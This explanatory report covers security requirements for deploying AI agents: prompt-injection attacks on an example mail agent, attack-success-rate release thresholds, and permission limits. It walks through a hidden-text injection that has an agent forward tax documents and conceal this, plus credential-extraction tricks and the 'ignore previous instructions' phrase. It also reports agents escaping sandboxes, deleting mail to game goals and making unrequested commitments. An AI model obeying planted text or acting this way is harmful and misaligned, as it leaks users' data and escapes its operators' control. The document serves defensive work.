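# Security requirements for deploying AI agents: release thresholds, continuous testing and incident response

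## What an AI agent in production is and how it is attacked

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can send mail, run code, fill in web forms and change database records as well as produce text. Organisations now deploy agents with access to real accounts, and these agents work on material written by strangers, such as web pages, incoming mail and shared documents. Security requirements for agents are the rules an organisation sets itself about what it must establish before releasing an agent, how it repeats its tests when something changes, and what it does when somebody finds a weakness.

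The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers a workable one in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools and some discretion over their use. In practice, an agent differs from a chatbot because it works in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, describes an agent as planning a step, acting, observing the result, adjusting, and repeating until the task is done or it needs human input.

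### The parts, and who controls them

The rest of this report uses the example of a mail agent that a company provides to its staff. The agent reads a user's inbox, searches the web and sends mail from the user's address. In the example, a user asks it to summarise the unread messages and answer any that are urgent.

The model in this mail agent takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. Some of the text it produces is an answer for the user, and some is a request in a fixed format, for instance to search the inbox for messages from the bank. A second piece of software, the harness, picks up the request, runs the search, and adds the results to the text the model receives next. Everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the scaffold through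 which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps state and produces effects outside itself.

| Part | In the mail agent | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the text so far and proposes the next step | The developer, who trains it |
| Instructions | Standing rules ("ask before sending an attachment outside the company") and the user's request | The deployer, who puts the agent into service, writes the rules; the user writes the request |
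| Harness | Assembles the model's input, runs its tool requests, keeps logs | The deployer, or a supplier of ready-made harnesses |
| Tools | Inbox search, web search, sending mail | Tool providers build them; deployer and user choose which to switch on |
| Credentials | The token that lets the agent into the user's mailbox | The user grants access; the deployer stores and limits it |
| Memory | Notes kept from one session to the next | The deployer's software stores them, but their content comes from whatever the agent has read |

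One company can fill several of these roles. When they are split between companies, no company can test the whole agent alone, because the developer does not know which tools a deployer will attach and the deployer cannot retrain the model. The table also leaves out incoming mail, which anyone with the user's address can send. According to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), operators control the layer that joins the model to its tools, but they have to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

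### One injection, from planted message to leaked data

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content the agent reads. It is direct when the instructions are in the user's own prompt, and indirect when they are in a web page, an email, a file or a tool's output. An indirect injection against the mail agent could go like this.

1. The attacker sends the user a dull message about an invoice. Below the visible text, in white letters on a white background, is a paragraph addressed to any assistant that processes the mailbox. It asks the assistant to find the user's latest tax documents, forward them to an address that looks like an accountant's, and leave this step out of its summary.
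2. On Monday the user asks for the summary. The user has not opened the attacker's message and has no need to.
3. The harness fetches the unread mail with the user's credentials and adds all of it, the attacker's paragraph included, to the text that already holds the deployer's rules and the user's request.
4. The model processes this as one run of text. If the attack works, the model's next output is a request to search the inbox for tax documents.
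5. The harness runs the search, because searching the inbox is something this agent may do. The documents enter the model's input, and the next output is a request to forward them. The mail server sees a valid token and sends the message.
6. The model writes the summary. The user reads an accurate account of the morning's mail, with one item missing.

The attacker did not guess a password or crash any component, but did need the agent to have several abilities at once. The Frontier Model Forum brief describes a similar email attack, which depends on an agent that reads text from unknown senders, can access sensitive data, and can communicate externally. Removing the agent's ability to send email does not necessarily stop it from communicating externally. If it can still fetch web pages, it can leak data by requesting a URL on the attacker's site that contains the stolen text.

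OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also describes the forwarded tax documents as a hypothetical case, and it reports a similar, real exploit. OpenAI had trained a second model to attack Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. The attacking model planted an email in a test inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

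The outcome depends on step 4, which can fail because of how language models work. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares the attack with the older SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which tells the database engine which part of its input is data so that the engine never executes that part. A language model has no equivalent way to mark data. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and the deployer's rules, the user's request and the attacker's paragraph are all part of that text. David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a privileged program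 that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges.

The mail agent is only one surface, meaning a setting where an agent works and an attacker can reach it. Dehghantanha describes a coding agent whose user asks it to find a popular project and set it up. The project's introductory file contains an instruction for the AI to download and run a program, which the agent can do through its command line. On any surface, memory can make an attack last longer. If the mail agent saves a note that invoices should always be copied to the false accountant, deleting the original message does not remove the note, and the agent may act on it weeks later. Tools can also carry an attack, because whatever a tool returns goes straight into the model's input.

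### Hijacked, or overstepping uninstructed

An agent can also do damage when nobody has attacked it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. It might switch off security updates because they force restarts. This is usually called specification gaming, which means that an action meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. Similarly, if the user tells the mail agent to get the unread count to zero, it could do so by deleting unread messages from clients.

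An agent can therefore cause harm with or without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* adds that a user may direct the agent to do harm, through malice or carelessness. These sources of harm require partly different fixes. Making the agent more resistant to planted text would not prevent the deletion of the client mail, while clearer instructions from the user would do little to stop the forged invoice attack. Tight limits on what the agent can access help in both cases, which is one reason so many people advocate them.

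In October 2026, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary guide written with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. An executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, whatever its level of capability. The guide sets out ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it says some may also suit deployers. It defines an SI control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to set the scope of the task or secure human oversight. The guide defines a near-miss as an occurrence that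 stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

An action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. In a footnote, the agencies classify actions that result from a prompt injection as instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The leak of the tax documents therefore falls outside the definition of a control incident, but it meets the older US definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers events that jeopardise the confidentiality of information without lawful authority. According to NIST, a control incident starts from an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident happens to a system or to the information in it. The two can overlap, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to. A control incident can also lie wholly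 outside computer security, for instance if an agent makes a payment that nobody authorised.

To tell the failures apart, an investigator has to reconstruct what the agent read before it acted, because a message in the user's "sent" folder looks the same whichever failure produced it. Some cases are also hard to classify. Suppose a harmless newsletter says "reply to confirm your order" and the mail agent replies, committing the company to a purchase. The agent followed an instruction in the newsletter, but the newsletter's writer was not an adversary, and under the definition's wording the reply would seem to count as uninstructed.

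### Why ordinary release rules fit badly

Most software teams decide what to release using CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery), an automated pipeline that builds, tests and releases each change to a program. The pipeline includes release gates, which are conditions a version must meet before it goes further. A typical gate is a set of regression tests, which a team keeps from past repairs and reruns to check that old faults have not returned. This works because conventional code mostly behaves the same way each time it runs, so a test that passes today should pass tomorrow if nobody changes the code.

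NIST asked industry and researchers about agent security in early 2026. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that basic security practice still applies to agents but needs adapting. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* points out that an agent given exactly the same task twice may produce different results, so passing a test once does not show that the agent will pass it again. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. In NIST's tests, each scenario pairs a legitimate task with one planted by the attacker, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the planted task.

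An attack is more likely to succeed at least once if it is tried more often. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. For an attack that works one time in a hundred, a release test that runs it once will miss it 99% of the time, while an attacker who sends a hundred emails has about a 63% chance of getting through. Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is only a guide, but repeated attempts do raise the success rate. When NIST tried five attacks 25 times each on a model from October 2024, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A success rate is close to meaningless unless it is reported with the surface, the attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place (the filters, confirmations and monitors around the model).

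An agent's behaviour can also change without the code change that starts a pipeline. OpenAI responded to the attacks on Atlas partly by training a new model and rolling it out to every user of the browser's agent. When a deployer builds on another company's model, a similar update may alter the agent even though the deployer has not edited any code. Anthropic warns that a tool running on someone else's server can also change its behaviour at any time after a customer has approved it. The mail agent's memory and inbox change every day.

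A team that finds an ordinary vulnerability can usually fix it and write a test to prove the fix. Prompt injection is harder to fix because no known filter reliably separates instructions from data. A team can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but David C notes that an attacker can reword it in endless ways. He says subtler methods, such as marking outside text as data or training models to give it less weight, make attacks harder, but he advises suspicion of any product that claims to stop them. OpenAI also thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, despite its commercial interest in saying otherwise. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models and hijacked every model at least once.

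A release rule that requires zero known weaknesses would therefore keep every such agent out of service, so organisations need another basis for the decision. Most combine three approaches but differ over which they should rely on most. The first is to release the agent once its measured attack success rate, for a stated attacker and surface, is below a threshold set in advance. The second is to assume that some injections will succeed and to put limits around the model so that a hijacked agent can steal or break little. The third, closest to OpenAI's account of Atlas, is to treat every release as provisional, attack the live system constantly, and fix its weaknesses before outsiders find them.

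## The case for a numerical release threshold

Before testing, a team that adopts a numerical threshold writes down the attack success rate at which it will refuse to release. Suppose the team behind the mail agent has set its limit at 1% and measures 3% two days before launch. It must then either delay the launch or get a signed exception from someone with the authority to grant one. Without the limit, people who have already promised the agent to others would decide whether 3% is acceptable, and those promises can make them more willing to accept it.

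A rate also lets the team compare one version with the next. In a post about its Chrome extension, a browser agent, Anthropic describes testing with an attacking program that tries and combines known injection techniques, with 100 attempts in each test environment. When Claude Opus 4.5 (a model Anthropic has since replaced) ran with no safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks it encountered succeeded. The safeguards from the extension's first preview lowered that to 7.6%, and improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. For Sonnet 4, an older model, the rate fell from 13.8% to 10.7% and then to 2.0%. A list of features would have mentioned classifiers both times, without showing that the first set of safeguards did almost nothing for Opus 4.5.

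Buyers can use the number too. A company choosing between two mail agents cannot inspect how the suppliers trained their models, but it can name a test, ask both suppliers for their rate on it, and put that rate in the contract. Anthropic says it publishes its results partly to inform customers' deployment decisions. Developers also seem to regard low rates as a selling point. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who was more excited by Claude Opus 5's injection resistance than by any of its other evaluation scores.

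### What a complete threshold specifies

"Attack success below 1%" is too vague to decide whether to release an agent, because a success rate means little without the conditions under which it was measured. A usable threshold specifies seven things in advance. The example below is illustrative, and no organisation has adopted it.

| Item | The mail agent's gate (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Surface | A staff inbox with web search and sending switched on, and the same permissions staff will have |
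| Harm | Private data reaches any address or server outside the company |
| Attacker | A red-team program and a human tester, who can send mail and publish web pages, see how the agent reacts, and revise |
| Attempts | 300, as 10 attempts in each of 30 scenarios |
| Safeguards | On, as in the product; the team also records a run with them off |
| Permitted rate | No successes |
| Exceptions | The head of security, in writing, for at most 30 days, and never the manager who owns the launch |

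The harm, as worded, includes the leak through a web address as well as the forwarded email. The red team, which attacks the system with its owner's permission, can count successful attacks without arguing over each one by planting marked documents in the test inbox and having a program search all outgoing data for the marks.

For lesser harms, the team could allow one unauthorised message without private data, three deletions that a backup can reverse, and fifteen summaries that omit or distort a message, each in 300 attempts. These limits are judgements about damage, and another company might reasonably choose others. For example, the resignation letter that OpenAI's attacking model got Atlas to send contained nothing confidential, but many employers would also want a limit of zero for such messages.

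Separate thresholds for each type of harm matter because an average can hide a high rate of the harm a deployer cares about most. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in realistic workplace software, where ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions make mistakes more likely. These tests mostly concern overstepping rather than hijacking. Without extra instructions, Astra caused a harmful outcome in 3.4% of cases overall, but the rate was 6.8% for unauthorised transactions, 4.3% for data exfiltration (moving data somewhere it should not go) and zero for destructive actions. Astra would therefore pass a 5% ceiling on overall harm but fail the same ceiling on unauthorised transactions.

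The same tests show why a threshold has to specify the safeguards as well as the harm. OpenAI reran them with a confirmation policy, which instructs the agent when to pause for the user's approval. Unauthorised transactions fell to 4.3%, but data exfiltration was roughly unchanged at 4.5%, so a company worried about leaks would apparently gain very little from the policy.

An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. In tests by Gray Swan, a security firm that specialises in attacking AI systems, strong prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, a rate of 4.7% would grow to about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates are lower, presumably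 because some scenarios resist nearly every attack. A team therefore cannot calculate the hundred-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate and has to measure it by making a hundred attempts.

Whoever sets a threshold also has to choose what to count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The attacker succeeded in 0.56% of 8,000 attempts in coding tests and 0.54% of 2,800 in computer-use tests, where the model operates a graphical interface. The coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while all of the roughly 15 computer-use successes came from one scenario out of 14. The model would therefore pass both sets of tests under a limit of 1% of attempts, but only the computer-use tests under a limit of one scenario in ten.

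One concentrated weakness may be easier to repair than thirteen scattered ones, but it is also easier for an attacker to use once found. The mail agent's gate allows zero successes for its worst harm, so both counts must be zero. For the lesser harms, the team would have to specify which count the limit applies to.

How demanding a threshold is also depends on the attacker used to test it. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist all of them and still fail against a new one. Its coding and computer-use tests use Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks by searching and learning from results. For coding, Shade trained on earlier models and then attacked the new ones in the same scenarios. For computer use, it trained directly on the test cases. Anthropic says this deliberately favors the attacker, since a real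 one usually doesn't know the details of the target deployment and risks detection with every try. The mail agent's testers have a similar advantage, because they see the agent's reactions and an outsider mostly would not.

A deployer can set the permitted rate by deciding how many leaks it could tolerate in a year. If it could tolerate $L$ leaks and $N$ injected messages will reach its agents in that time, the rate should be no higher than $L/N$. Even one attacker can make $N$ large, because a single planted text can affect every agent that reads it. One message sent to 10,000 staff mailboxes would cause about 140 leaks at a success rate of 1.4%, and about 8 at 0.08%. Anthropic says that a 1% rate still represents meaningful risk.

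By this measure, the mail agent's gate is rather weak for a big company. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the test rules out only true success rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a 1% rate, one message sent to 10,000 mailboxes would cause about a hundred leaks, so a company that size would need to test with thousands of attempts.

The team also has to fix the number of attempts beforehand, because a threshold of "no successes" gets harder to meet as testing goes on, and a team that can stop whenever it likes can improve its chance of passing by testing less. One of 1,290 browser attack attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 (the predecessor of Opus 5) with its safeguards on. A tester who had made only a random 300 of those attempts would most likely have seen no successes.

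### The rates that developers publish

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures among the cards discussed here, and they vary so much by environment that a single rate for the model would mean very little. The VentureBeat article on Claude Opus 4.6, whose card dates from February 2026, gives an extreme example. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. In a graphical interface with extended thinking on (the model reasons at length before it acts), a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A buyer who read only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk of letting the model operate office desktops.

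Later models do far better, but their results are still uneven. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against four models, all with extended thinking, which Anthropic reported in July 2026. Each cell gives the rate without safeguards, then the rate with them.

| Model | Coding (40 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | Computer use (14 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | Browser (129 scenarios, 10 attempts each) |
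|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 2.09% | 7.14% / 5.11% | 31.5% / 0.08% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.18% | 0.54% / 0.25% | 3.70% / 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.09% | 2.25% / 1.46% | 0.93% / 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% / 0.41% | 0.82% / 0.46% | 29.7% / 0% |

The safeguards differ between columns. The coding and computer use tests use probes that inspect each tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it. The browser tests use what Anthropic calls auto mode, which adds a classifier that can block dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past checks on both what the model reads and what the agent does.

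For the browser tests, Anthropic placed attacks by professional red-teamers in environments that were absent from the models' training and where the agent was sure to encounter the attack. A program checked whether each injection had worked. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 scenarios, compared with 81 for Opus 4.8. With auto mode on, they succeeded in none of the scenarios for Opus 5 and in one for Opus 4.8.

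With auto mode, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both have a 0% attack success rate in the browser. Opus 5 resists most of the attacks by itself, but nearly 30% of attempts succeed against Mythos 5 without safeguards, so it depends on auto mode to stop those attacks. An attacker who found a way around auto mode would therefore succeed much more often against Mythos 5. That is why the mail agent's team records a run with safeguards off, even though the release depends on the run with them on. Probes alone do much less than auto mode. In computer use, they lowered Opus 4.8's attack success rate only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from seven to eight.

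The table shows no overall winner either. Sonnet 5 has the lowest rates in the browser and in coding without safeguards, but an attack is about four times as likely to succeed against it as against Opus 5 in computer use. The relevant column for a deployer is the one for the surface it will use. The mail agent doesn't quite match any of the three surfaces, so its deployer would have to run its own test.

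Since July, Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5 and, in November, Claude Mythos 5.2. The September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often Anthropic's models overstepped with no attacker involved. Anthropic put the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and set them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A release threshold could cover this behaviour as well as injection, since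 a team can count both in much the same way.

In the Astra card, OpenAI instead reports the rate at which the defending model succeeds, averaged over its queries. On indirect prompt injection, this rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenfold reduction. OpenAI runs these tests with GPT-Red, its own attacking model, which it also uses to train its models to resist attacks. The prompt injection section does not break the figure down by surface or show the rate with and without safeguards, so a deployer cannot find a separate rate for the browser or the mailbox. VentureBeat singled out the Opus 4.8 card's breakdown by surface as something other developers' cards lacked.

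Both companies also report results from a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan built it with Anthropic, other developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI. It reuses attacks that people found in a public competition to test new models in coding, computer use and tool use. The harms include data theft, data destruction and unwanted payments. Anthropic ran a version with 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. With one attempt, the rates were 0.2% and 0.5%.

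Anthropic ran the same attacks on its competitors' models and included the results in its card. The most resistant of these models was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% after 15 attempts. The three variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 ranged from 20.0% (Sol) to 43.9% (Luna). Anthropic says the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because the competition that produced the attacks had used that model as a target.

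### Comparing rates from different tests

Critics of numerical thresholds correctly point out that rates from different test sets can't be ranked against each other. For example, Anthropic's card reports a rate of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark after 15 attempts, while OpenAI reports 27.0% for nominally the same model and benchmark after the same number of attempts. The attacks differ. OpenAI's figure comes from 1,810 attacks drawn from two rounds of the competition, while Anthropic's comes from 1,130. The model may also differ slightly, since OpenAI notes that its figures for older models can reflect later versions.

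Many buyers would like to compare Astra's 8.5% score in OpenAI's card with Opus 5's 2.0% in Anthropic's, but the gap doesn't mean that Opus 5 is four times as hard to hijack. The two models faced different attacks, and OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards enabled while Anthropic tested Opus 5 without them. Opus 5 may well be harder to hijack, but confirming that would require more than these two scores.

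Comparisons within one test set are much more reliable. On OpenAI's set of attacks, Astra scored 8.5%, a large improvement on Sol's 27.0%. On Anthropic's set, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8. Readers still have to check the test conditions, because Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. Any such safeguards would tend to favour the competitors, which makes Anthropic's lead more credible, but Anthropic also chose which results to publish.

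The objection therefore rules out a universal limit, such as an industry rule that every agent must score below 1% on whatever test its maker prefers. It only slightly weakens the case for a limit that one team applies to successive versions of one agent on a fixed test. A buyer can also avoid the problem by running the same attacks on every product it is considering.

A fixed test also becomes less useful as models approach the maximum score. Anthropic retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and OpenAI dropped two of its own injection evaluations for a similar reason. A release threshold based on those tests would let almost every agent pass. When a team replaces its test, it can run the deployed agent on both the old and new tests and use the results to set the new threshold. Otherwise, the team couldn't tell whether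 a jump from 0.2% to 4% came from a worse agent or a harder test.

### A reported rate or a stopping rate

In the prompt injection sections of their cards for Opus 5 and Astra, Anthropic and OpenAI report the rates they reached but not a rate that would have stopped the release. Either company may have an internal limit, but a buyer who sees that Opus 5 scored 3.70% in the browser without safeguards cannot tell whether 6% would have delayed the release.

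The post about the Chrome extension comes closer to linking a number with a decision. In it, Anthropic says the improvements in robustness "informed" its decision to move the extension from a research preview to a wider beta release. This is some evidence that measurements influence the company's release decisions, but the post doesn't specify what result would have kept the extension in preview.

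OpenAI required Astra models to go through what it calls blocking alignment evaluations before staff could use them widely as coding agents, but it gives no pass mark in its description of that requirement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, asking what higher number would have triggered one.

Actual numerical release rules have come from the networking company Cisco, which tested 15 models from five developers. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, Cisco compared attacks made in a single message with attacks that develop over a conversation. It proposed two rules:

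- A developer should hold a model for further safety review if its attack success rate rises by more than three percentage points on the attack techniques and types of content where success rates are highest.
- People should review a model manually before deployment if its single-message and conversation rates differ by more than 15 points.

Eight of the 15 models would have needed the manual review. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for instance, had a rate of 2.7% for single messages and 24.7% for conversations, a gap of 22 points. Claude Opus 4.6's rates were 3.6% and 16.2%, which keeps it just inside the limit.

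A great merit of these rules is that anyone can tell whether a model has broken them. But Cisco designed them around base models in conversation, and they transfer poorly to agents with tools. For an agent like Opus 5, against which 0.56% of attack attempts in coding succeed, a rise of three percentage points would multiply the rate by more than six without triggering a review. The first rule also allows slow decline, because four consecutive releases could each be two points worse, for a total of eight points, without any of them being held. The second rule would allow the release of a model against which 60% of attacks of both kinds succeeded, because the gap between the two rates would be zero.

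A fixed ceiling addresses all three problems. The mail agent's gate has a ceiling for each harm. Its team could also compare each new model with the previous version and take a second look at any that passes but does noticeably worse. The developer's published rates can help the team choose which models to try first, but they cannot replace the team's own 300 attempts.

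## The case for limits on what the agent can do

A mail agent that resists all 300 test attacks may still fail against the next one, which nobody can predict. People who would base release decisions on limits on what the agent can do therefore assume that an injection has already succeeded. They want to settle before launch what the hijacked agent can reach.

The expected damage from injections is roughly $N \times p \times D$, where $N$ is the number of planted messages that reach the agents, $p$ is the share that succeed and $D$ is the average damage per success. Training and filters lower $p$, while limits lower $D$. A team can only estimate $p$, and the estimate holds for the attackers it tested with. It can establish much of $D$ by checking permissions, because a mail server that blocks messages to outside addresses does so however clever the injection is. An agent that cannot open the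 tax documents cannot leak them, whether injections succeed 5% or 0.05% of the time.

OpenAI relies heavily on constant testing for Atlas, but it gives companies similar advice. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells them to assess each agent's "effective blast radius", the harm it could still do with controls in place, and to identify the worst outcome it can cause before someone else has to make a decision. If an agent reads customer records and drafts replies, requiring a person to approve every reply limits what the agent can send. But the agent has still read the records and could leak them by another route.

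### Where each control breaks the attack

The attack on the mail agent works only if the agent can search for the tax documents, send them out, and write a summary that hides both actions. The usual controls interrupt the attack at different points, and most still leave part of it possible.

The mail server forwarded the documents because the request carried the user's own token. If the agent has its own identity, the server can distinguish mail the agent sends for the user from mail the user sends, and apply stricter rules to the agent. A separate identity doesn't stop an attack by itself, but several other controls depend on it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving every agent a separate identity with its own keys, and credentials that expire when the job is done. Expiry would stop an attacker who had copied the token from using it on Tuesday, but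 it would not have protected the tax documents, which were stolen during Monday's task.

Least privilege would have stopped the search, because an agent that summarises and answers unread mail only needs permission to read unread messages and reply to their senders. With only those permissions, it would get an error when it tried to search the archive. The agencies' examples of excessive access include a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. But the user may later ask for last year's invoice, which the agent can't find without more access. The agencies suggest granting extra access for that sub-task and withdrawing it immediately afterwards. This is safe only if something other than the model controls when to grant it.

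If the agent cannot forward the documents, the attacker can still try to make it open a web address that contains their text. A list of permitted network destinations prevents this, but is hard to apply to an agent that has to search the web. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a compromise for a travel assistant, which may open links returned by trusted sources but not addresses it has constructed itself. Email needs its own list of permitted recipients, because it leaves through the company's server and the network list does not control where the server sends it.

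Sandboxing matters less for the mail agent than for a coding agent, which might run a malicious program by following instructions in a project's README file. The program would still run in a well-built sandbox, but it could not reach the user's other files and accounts. The mail agent would need a sandbox if it opened attachments in other software.

An attacker could also use the planted paragraph to ask for the mailbox token. A model cannot repeat a secret it has never received, so the harness should keep the token in a separate store and attach it to each request after the model has written the request.

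A confirmation prompt can stop the agent from forwarding the documents if the user notices what is wrong. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. A user is much more likely to catch the problem when the prompt says "Forward three tax documents to this outside address" than when it says "Allow the mail tool?" The harness or the mail server must also block the action until the user approves it. In the Astra tests, OpenAI only instructed the agent when to ask for confirmation, and data exfiltration hardly changed.

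Confirmation also helps when there is no attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. A confirmation prompt might have prevented the removal, but the booking system could also have refused both requests. OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits.

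The user's summary does not mention the forwarded documents, and only a log records the search and the forwarding, so the agent must not be able to alter that log. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete logs.

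Some harmful actions pass every permission check. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked for. OpenAI proposes granting authority for a particular task and sending any new commitment to an independent approver.

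### Four gaps that NVIDIA kept finding

Companies often omit these controls, judging by NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*. The chip maker's red team spent six months assessing agents that ranged from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. When an agent proved exploitable, the team typically found the same gaps:

- The agent did not restrict who could use it. Several agents held individual users' credentials but were open to any authorised user on the internal network.
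- Its tools could run arbitrary code. Even without a command line, an agent that can write files may be able to change a configuration file that another program later executes.
- Nothing limited its outgoing network connections.
- Passwords and tokens lay in plain text where the agent could read them.

The last two gaps show why one control is rarely enough. When a company had properly restricted outgoing connections, the attackers had to do everything through the agent, which made them slower and their results less reliable, but they could still often extract credentials through the chat window. In one method, they led the agent through a series of plausible errors until it concluded that a secret was causing them and revealed it.

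The defence NVIDIA's team met most often was a system prompt telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model judging inputs or outputs. Attackers regularly got past it by saying they were administrators or were "debugging". They also asked coding agents to install a malicious package, which looks like a routine request but runs the attacker's code. NVIDIA concludes that something outside the model has to enforce the controls.

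NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or a success rate, so this is expert testimony rather than a measurement. Its recommended sandboxes include one of its own products. Many of the attacks came from someone talking directly to the agent, which makes them better evidence about malicious insiders than about planted email. The mail agent's team could still check for all four gaps in an afternoon, without running any injection tests.

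### Which abilities an agent may combine

A tool that looks safe on its own can become dangerous when the agent also has another. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining three abilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and external communication. Removing any one of them would have stopped the theft of the tax documents. A buyer can check for this combination by listing an agent's tools, without knowing how well the model resists attacks.

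Meta published a broader version in October 2025. Until research allows developers to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable check. Willison's rule concerns stolen data. Meta's mainly adds "change state", so it also covers an agent that deletes records or makes payments.

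The mail agent has all three properties, and Meta works through a nearly identical example. A company could remove A by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders. It could remove B by running the agent in a test environment without private data. It could restrict C by letting the agent write only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft. The first option doesn't work if the agent has to answer new customers, and the second doesn't work for real mail, so most companies would presumably choose the third.

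Applying the rule to each session separately leaves a gap when an agent has memory. The agent can save a note containing an attacker's text on Monday, when sending is switched off, and read it on Tuesday, when sending is on and the agent otherwise reads only trusted mail. A team using the rule would therefore have to treat notes from Monday's session as untrusted. Mail from trusted senders poses a similar problem, because a colleague can forward a stranger's message.

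Meta does not claim that the rule is sufficient. The rule does not cover the agent's own mistakes or less serious results of injection, such as false information in a summary. An attacker who can't steal the tax documents may still be able to make the mail agent report that an invoice is genuine.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

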